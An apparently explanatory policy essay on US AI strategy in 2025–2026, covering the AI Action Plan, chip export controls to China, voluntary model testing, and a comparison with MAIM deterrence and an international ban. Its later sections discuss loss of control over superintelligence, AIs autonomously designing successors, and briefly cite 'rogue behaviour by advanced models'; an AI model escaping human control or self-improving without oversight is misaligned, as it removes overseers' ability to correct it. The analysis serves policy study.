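# US government AI policy in 2025 as a rejection of both deterrence and prohibition

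## What the US government said in 2025

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it in 2025, but several American companies said they aimed to, and China also had strong developers. Governments face the hard question of what to do if a rival, or their own companies, may soon succeed.

The United States under President Donald Trump followed a race-to-win policy, based on the view that safety and prosperity come from staying ahead of rivals, chiefly China, in building and spreading AI. Two competing proposals start from the opposite premise, that racing toward superintelligence is the danger. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Under an international ban, states would agree not to develop superintelligence, either permanently or until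 stated conditions are met, and would verify one another's compliance.

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. On 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, summarises it as an instruction to senior officials to end every Biden measure that regulated advanced models. Trump also gave his staff 180 days to write a national plan.

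### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance first set out the policy in full on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The series of meetings had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. Vance opened by telling the delegates, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," and said his subject was "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

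Vance made four points. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the partner of choice for countries adopting it. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and must not be used for censorship. And he said the administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", because AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". A superintelligence would by definition outdo people at nearly all mental work, so in that last claim Vance was describing a technology that does not pose the problem the other two camps worry about.

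Vance also said that the loudest calls for regulation very often come from companies that already lead the market, and that when such a company asks for safety rules, a government should ask whom the rules would benefit. This is a fair warning about licensing schemes, which only large firms can afford. But it doesn't settle whether a given rule is needed, and it hardly applies to an international ban, because the leading developers would lose the most under one.

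He spoke differently about rival states. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". So he accepted that some AI capabilities are threatening and that governments should act to keep some people from having them, but he did not accept that the United States should hold back as well. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and drew the lesson that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. Supporters of MAIM or of the ban would say that superintelligence is not safe even in the right hands, because its makers may lose control of it and other states will fear it whoever holds it.

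He closed by conceding that his emphasis on opportunity did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but he added that "focus matters".

The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also declined, while some 60 countries, including China, signed. The statement was mild and non-binding, and contained no prohibition or threat of force. The refusal therefore shows how little shared language the administration would endorse, but not what American officials thought of a ban. Commentators at the time thought the administration was targeting Europe. The Los Angeles Times headlined its article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that admired the speech, describes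 Vance's treatment of European-style precautionary regulation as a "full-throated rejection".

### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had ordered, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", appeared on 23 July 2025. It recommends over 90 federal actions in 23 pages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits it to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser.

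The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The main reason it gives is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. A few pages later, the plan adds a different goal, that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, and "dominance" covers both.

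The recommendations fall under three "pillars". The innovation pillar is mostly about removing obstacles. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome AI laws. It also favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This would make AI harder to restrain under any scheme, since no government can recall a model once copies are in circulation. The infrastructure pillar deals with permits for data centres, the electricity grid and chip factories, under the motto "Build, Baby, Build!" The third pillar, diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI to allies with export controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries.

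Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compared the AI race to the space race, which America won, and wrote that America must now win again. The comparison assumes that a rival has little reason to interfere. The race to the Moon had a finish line, and the American landing did not harm the Soviet Union in a way that gave Moscow reason to prevent it by force. But if superintelligence might give its first owner decisive power over everyone else, a rival has good reason to interfere before the finish. The Hill found that outside observers mostly accepted that the race was real and worth winning, but compared it to the arms race as readily as to the space race. The nuclear arms race is a less comfortable precedent for the policy, because it led its participants to mutual deterrence and then to arms control.

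Some of the plan fits the slogan badly. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI policy documents, includes a section on understanding why models behave as they do (interpretability), keeping them under human direction (control) and making them hold up under attack (robustness). The section begins with the admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan therefore recommends a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, and a public exercise in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

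A safety researcher could have written much of that, but would have given a broader reason for it. America's AI Action Plan says that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and that understanding them better would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" there. The plan does not discuss whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves, although the same research might help to answer that question.

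On testing, America's AI Action Plan came closer to the concerns of those who favored deterrence or prohibition. It said the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks by aiding cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for such risks together with their developers. Because America was ahead, the plan said, its own models would give an early look at what adversaries would soon have. The plan also called for CAISI to examine foreign systems for backdoors and for the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects.

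Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out the testing section for praise on the day of publication, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The caution was apt, because developers take part in these evaluations as partners and the plan sets no result at which a company would have to delay or stop. By contrast, the biosecurity section calls for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders at every institution with federal research funding, and for enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation". The plan therefore recommends binding safety rules for laboratories that use the products of AI-assisted biology, but not for the companies that build AI.

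### Three senses of "rejection"

R Street's phrase was accurate about European regulation. Rejecting a proposal can mean at least three things, and whether the same word fits MAIM or an international ban depends on which is meant.

The plainest form of rejection is explicit refusal. An official with authority to speak for the government names the proposal, or its central demand, and turns it down. The US refused in this way when it decided not to sign the text in Paris, but that text contained no proposal for deterrence or prohibition.

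A government may also adopt an incompatible policy, meaning one it cannot carry out while doing what the proposal requires. A policy can be incompatible even if no one in the government has read the proposal. The test is whether the state can continue what it is doing and also do or tolerate everything the proposal would oblige it to. This takes some care to judge, because a policy can conflict with one part of a proposal and provide another.

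The weakest sense of "rejection" is silence. Governments ignore most outside proposals without forming a view of them, and Vance could not have answered the MAIM paper in Paris because it came out the following month. Silence is somewhat stronger evidence of rejection in a national AI strategy, where one would expect a government that took superintelligence seriously to discuss it. The Action Plan refers to "frontier" and "most powerful" AI but does not mention superintelligence, and it contains no argument against deterrence by sabotage or against a ban. Based on that document alone, "rejection" has to mean either incompatibility or silence.

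### How long the hands-off line lasted at home

The government's hands-off attitude toward AI lasted a little over fifteen months, but the limits on what it would compel AI companies to do largely remained after the changes of 2026.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio had recommended such testing in partnership with developers in July 2025. The agreements were a change of emphasis, though Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents them as a sharp change from innovation "without guardrails".

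Trump was due to sign a broader executive order on 21 May. He postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, reportedly after calls from technology executives and from Sacks, who had by then left his post (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June gives the government 30 days.

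The duties in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* fall on federal agencies. They had to strengthen their own cyber defences, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Under a clause Trump added, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could carry out AI research without human help, the main prospect MAIM is meant to deter, would not be covered on that account.

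Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said within days it would go along with the order. On 4 August, leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is or what happens if a model does badly.

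Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June (Klare dates it to 6 June). It binds the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and imposes duties on companies only through their contracts with these agencies. Agencies must adopt advanced models faster, test them, and ensure that no supplier can disable or materially alter a system that troops depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. They must also prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable. The memorandum offers "willing" companies help securing their most advanced models.

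Part of the background was a quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to keep the Pentagon from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. "Control" in the memorandum therefore means, in good part, the government's control over its suppliers.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Klare sees a move to "a more cautious, custodial stance", which he attributes to rogue behaviour by advanced models, the Anthropic dispute, and the hacking ability of a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. According to an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, Washington had kept its innovation-first, low-regulation approach. The texts support the Fudan reading on what companies must do. But Klare is right that officials had begun to treat the newest American models as a security problem in themselves, a view few of them expressed in early 2025.

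Trump and the industry then reached an accord on 29 September 2026. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies undertook to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. These steps are voluntary, though the text leaves open that they may one day become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

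On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Official American documents after that date may therefore use the phrase for ordinary software, and an official who praises "super intelligence" is not necessarily endorsing AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

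The new vocabulary appeared again within a week, in the name of the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. An intelligence chief thus heads the effort, whereas the 2025 plan had assigned model testing to the Commerce Department. These appointments do not by themselves require anything of developers, and in that respect the Force left the voluntary arrangements of June and September unchanged.

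## Export controls, AI exports and the meaning of dominance

"Dominance" covers two goals: a capability lead, in which the best models and the largest computing clusters are American, and market share, in which companies and governments around the world run American models on American chips. Across most of the world the two goals are compatible, since selling chips to Japan or Poland earns American firms money for research and brings no rival closer to the frontier. They conflict in China, where every advanced chip sold adds to both America's market share and the computing power of its closest competitor. The distinction matters for the comparison with MAIM and with a ban because a rival has much more reason to fear an American capability lead than American chip sales.

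In the third pillar of the Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the United States must drive adoption of American AI "throughout the world" and also stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". They did not say which goal should take priority if the two conflicted.

### Keeping chips and tools from adversaries

The plan calls denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, requiring exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. BIS refused licences for the strongest chips by default. The plan kept this system and focused on smuggling. It told Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to find out where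 smugglers were diverting chips, and to check more buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer.

It also told officials to explore location verification, meaning chip features that show which country a chip is in. One way to do this is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow the area further. This would expose a chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai. It would reveal nothing about who is using a chip that has stayed in Singapore, which turned out to be a large gap. (The same feature could help to enforce a treaty.)

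The plan also calls for new export controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the major machines but leave many of their sub-systems uncontrolled. A Chinese firm that cannot buy a complete machine may still be able to buy parts for it, and use them to repair old equipment or build its own.

American controls work poorly if a Dutch or Japanese company fills the order instead, a problem the plan calls "backfill". Under the plan, Washington would ask allies to adopt American controls and could press those that don't with the Foreign Direct Product Rule or secondary tariffs. The rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software, so a foreign factory may need Washington's permission to sell its own products. Secondary tariffs would penalise a country's trade with the United States because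 of what it sells to a third country. None of these measures depends on what China does with its AI projects, which affects whether they count as deterrence.

### Full-stack exports

The plan offers the "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". Companies would form consortia and propose packages to the Commerce Department. Once Commerce had chosen among them, the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would help arrange deals that met American security requirements. Officials justified this on grounds of market share, writing that if America fails to meet the demand, these countries will turn to its rivals, and it will have made an "unforced error".

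By then the administration had removed one obstacle to such sales. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing tiers for chip exports worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS took eighteen months to issue the replacement.

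### The H20: restriction and reversal

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China, keeping its performance low enough to avoid earlier export controls. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. This policy of denial put the US capability lead ahead of an American company's revenue.

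The restriction lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the administration had signalled it would grant the licences. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and that America should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025), Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said America should take market share from Huawei, China's main chip designer, without selling China its best chips. Developers who build on one company's chips and software find it expensive to switch, and each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei. The Action Plan, with its language about denying adversaries computing power, came out on 23 July.

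Lutnick also linked the renewed sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). The administration was at least partly trading chips for minerals, which has little to do with either kind of dominance.

Senator Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the US and Chinese militaries (Slotkin 2025). She said the sales were as if President Truman had given the Soviet Union nuclear material. The comparison is too strong, since China makes its own AI chips and most buyers are commercial firms, but her point about the gap does not depend on it.

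In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed selling China only chips slightly better than the best it could make in quantity, while holding its total computing power to 10% of America's. The proposal aimed to give Chinese firms a reason to keep buying American chips while protecting the US lead. The cap would be hard to enforce because Washington would have to know how much computing power China has, including what Chinese companies make, smuggle and rent.

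Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting, and the authorities told large technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. If the purpose was to make China dependent, it was a mistake to announce it on television.

### The H200: selling the second-best chip

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds (Reuters, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). He had earlier announced a 15% share. In five months the limit on sales to China had risen from Nvidia's fourth-best chip to its second-best.

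The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One concerns memory speed. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, a figure that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The exporter must certify that:

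- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity they need;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment.

Officials defended the change mostly on grounds of market share. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said in a statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to the rule, its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Chris McGuire, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, recalls that since 2022 the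 aim had been "as large of a lead as possible". Staying ahead by any margin is a much weaker standard and leaves a lot of room for sales.

McGuire argued against the sales because of the quantity of chips involved. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China, and better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. Large numbers of older chips can also train the most advanced models, so withholding only the newest chip does not protect the lead. He estimated that three million H200s in a year, which he thought possible, would at least triple the computing power China could add at home.

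He and a colleague, Michael Horowitz, also argued that the policy could undermine its own aim. With enough chips, China could build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies for the countries that the full-stack packages are meant to win. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third CFR expert, doubted that China's dependence would last, because Beijing buys foreign technology to learn to do without it. If they are right, selling chips to China will reduce America's capability lead and, later, its market share. The January rule partly addressed these concerns by keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so those companies had a better chance of getting H200s for use in China than abroad.

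For a while the argument had little practical effect, since China wasn't buying. Sacks said in December that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

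*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its latest quarter. That was about half of what the weaker H20 had brought in during early 2025. Nvidia was also ending these shipments and leaving Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. So neither McGuire's flood of chips nor the lasting hold on Chinese developers that Lutnick had wanted came about.

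### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Chinese companies were meanwhile renting the use of chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy restricted Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer. By not replacing the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department let billions of dollars' worth of such chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

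The government published a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or several linked ones combined. That is about 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP each, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

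The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if they file monthly reports. The data-centre controls exempt systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The Action Plan had recommended similar pressure on third countries.

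The rule was a clear move towards protecting the American capability lead, even with some loss of market share. Five countries that might have joined the AI alliance now face licensing, and American chipmakers lose some of the demand from Chinese tenants. But the rule also protects American cloud companies by exempting them, since a data centre in Malaysia is easier to supply if an American firm runs it.

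The circumstances make it hard to read the rule as a considered change of strategy. A week earlier Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Lutnick was under intense pressure over his department's inaction, and Trump was leaving for a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. A statement from BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. (The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the same statement are ordinary AI chips, renamed under Trump's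 September order.)

### Which meaning prevailed

From April to July 2025, the government put the US lead in capability first. For the next sixteen months it gave priority to market share in decisions about China, though it never offered China Nvidia's best chips. The November rule put capability first again, but only for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It left in place the permission to sell H200s in China, and Nvidia itself stopped the shipments. Congress might yet go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in January 2026 that would let both chambers block licences and would forbid sales of anything stronger than the H200, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*.

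Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a steady long-term expansion of controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the four years, but the H20 and H200 decisions were more than a pause because they opened sales that the government had recently blocked. A deal over magnets helped bring about the July reversal, and a scandal at Nvidia strongly influenced the timing of the November rule, so officials did not settle the matter by choosing between the two meanings of dominance.

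## The policy compared with deterrence by sabotage

A month after Vance's speech in Paris, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers. They wanted a strong American AI industry and could have agreed with much of the Action Plan. They objected to a race to win because of what other states would do while America was winning.

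### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues begin by arguing that a state that alone possessed superintelligence would threaten the survival of every rival. It could design new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even learn to disarm a nuclear power. Its promises would not reassure a rival that had no means of enforcing them. Hendrycks later defended deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre. They doubt that Russia, for example, would take comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

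The severity of the threat depends on the size of the lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China would probably remain a great power if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, even if America reached superintelligence a week earlier.

Losing control of a superintelligence would threaten other countries too, including allies of the state that built it. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it expects the builder to keep control or lose it.

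The next premise is that states can stop a rival's AI project. Training the best models takes billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a few factories supply the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

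If this is right, a government considering a bid for dominance must expect to lose the project before it is complete, so it has good reason not to try. The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished the project instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

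Proponents of deterrence by sabotage most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the research and design their own successors. America's lead over China was perhaps six months in early 2025. That lead is modest at the ordinary pace of research, but it could become decisive if AIs began to do years of work in six months.

### The hands-off and monopoly strategies

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal with several alternatives, two of which resemble American policy. They also reject a moratorium. Under what they call the hands-off strategy, the government places no restrictions on developers, chips or models. It does not require tests even for weapons-related abilities, companies sell chips to anyone who can pay, and developers publish the weights of powerful models. Hendrycks and colleagues object that terrorists and hostile states would get dangerous capabilities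 too.

Under the monopoly strategy, one project races to superintelligence and its owner then dictates terms. The strategy is modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot the project's site and that China would not wait for it to succeed, so the race would provoke the attack it was meant to make impossible.

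The 2025 policy matches neither the hands-off strategy nor the monopoly strategy. It was close to hands-off at home, with voluntary testing and a preference for open-weight models, but a hands-off government would have had no export controls. It shared the monopoly strategy's goal. The White House opened the Action Plan with a statement by Trump that America must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the White House proposed no single national project, and several private companies kept competing with one another. A government seeking a monopoly would also be unlikely to let its main rival buy the H200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise takes the loosened chip controls as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

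A Chinese planner would still have to decide whether to believe the slogan or the sales figures. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that guesswork is dangerous because a rival decides whether to sabotage a project based on what it thinks the project is for.

### Where the policy and MAIM overlap

MAIM is only the deterrence part of the paper's strategy. The other parts are competitiveness and nonproliferation, and the administration shared much of both.

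Hendrycks and colleagues use "competitiveness" to mean strengthening the economy and the armed forces with AI, and making advanced chips at home in case a conflict over Taiwan cuts off the supply. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted the same things. In the plan, as AGORA reproduces it, they called for American chip factories, help for American drone makers, "aggressive" adoption of AI by the military, and agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

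Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The plan included tighter checks on chip smuggling and mandatory screening of DNA orders, though its support for open weights works against this goal. The paper proposes nonproliferation to limit what rogue actors can do and deterrence to limit what superpowers choose to do, whereas the administration aimed its chip controls mainly at China, a superpower.

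The plan does not propose deterring or sabotaging foreign AI projects, and it sets no line that a rival must not cross. It also does not address the possibility that a rival might attack an American project for fear of what that project would produce.

Two recommendations nevertheless bear on MAIM. One is for the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and others to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. A state would need this information to enforce MAIM. But the recommendation appears under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", beside one for regular comparisons of how far American and rival national security agencies have adopted AI, and its purpose seems to have been to find out who was ahead. Intelligence becomes part of deterrence only when the rival knows that the findings will lead to some response.

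The other recommendation is for data centres able to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals cannot deter a project that they cannot sabotage, and may strike while they still can. The recommendation does not directly conflict with this warning, because the plan's data centres are for military and intelligence agencies that run models on secret material, and protecting those is compatible with leaving a superintelligence project exposed to sabotage.

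A less conspicuous item in the policy comes closer to conflicting with deterrence by sabotage. Agencies would help leading developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, who are also the usual means of covert sabotage. The June 2026 memorandum renewed this offer. MAIM's supporters face some tension in their own position, because they also want to protect model weights from theft, and a company that keeps out a terrorist group's hackers will also keep out some of China's.

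### Why export controls are not deterrence

Export controls were part of the government's effort to hold back Chinese AI, but they differ from MAIM. David Abecassis's definition of deterrence helps to distinguish the two. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, he defines deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive. That requires a red line, a way to see when someone crosses it, and a threat the other side believes.

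Under denial of inputs, a Chinese lab would face the same restrictions on American chips whether it renounced superintelligence or began a recursion. The controls may slow the lab down in either case, but they give it no reason to choose one over the other.

Strategists also speak of "deterrence by denial", in which a state discourages an action by making it likely to fail, usually illustrated by arming an ally against invasion. Chip controls similarly make a Chinese bid for superintelligence less likely to succeed. But they would have that effect even if nobody in Beijing had considered such a bid, and Washington never offered to lift them in return for restraint. When it made chips part of a bargain in July 2025, it sought rare-earth magnets in return.

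Successful denial may increase the need for deterrence. If a rival's fear grows with America's lead, controls that widen the lead give the rival more reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. By this reasoning, selling H20s and H200s to China would have made the situation slightly safer, though Lutnick and Sacks defended the sales on different grounds.

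### If a recursion begins

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese lab is using thousands of AIs to design their successors without human researchers. Under the race-to-win policy, officials would share the intelligence, tighten chip controls further and help American companies go faster. The new controls would take effect slowly because the lab already has the chips it is using. Going faster would probably mean having American AIs design their successors in the same way.

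Under MAIM, Washington would tell Beijing that it regards the project as a bid for dominance, and would demand that the lab stop or admit inspectors. If Beijing refused, Washington would start with milder measures and escalate in steps, giving Beijing a chance to back down at each one.

If the lab were American, a government that accepted MAIM would expect the same demand from China, and perhaps worried calls from Britain and Japan about loss of control. It would restrain the company or negotiate inspections that applied to both the US and China, rather than move the project into a bunker.

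Under the 2025 policy, an American recursion would look like a victory. The Action Plan provides no way to stop one, and CAISI tests models only with the developer's agreement. The voluntary review of June 2026 would add little, because a company could run a recursion for months using models it never releases. If China made a threat, American officials would have no stated policy on whether to yield, negotiate or retaliate.

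The policy would treat a recursion as a triumph if an American company achieved it and as an emergency if a Chinese company did. MAIM's supporters would treat it as an emergency in either country. The United States could carry out most of the Action Plan under MAIM, including the new power lines and the full-stack exports, but it could not both complete a recursion alone and let China veto it.

### Visibility, red lines and escalation

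Whether this should trouble an American official depends on whether MAIM would work. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) lists seven conditions that kept nuclear deterrence stable, including clear attribution and retaliation that survives a first strike, and finds that MAIM securely meets none of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because sabotage can stop a project without any retaliation, and the risk of it can deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible. They are right about attribution and retaliation, but a state still has to see what its rival is doing, know when to act, and survive the consequences.

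Wildeford and Delaney note that developers may conceal training or spread it across many sites, making it harder to detect. Jason Ross Arnold adds in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and needed much less hardware than comparable American models. A state may be dominated by a rival if it overlooks a breakthrough, or may start an unnecessary war if it mistakes a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project.

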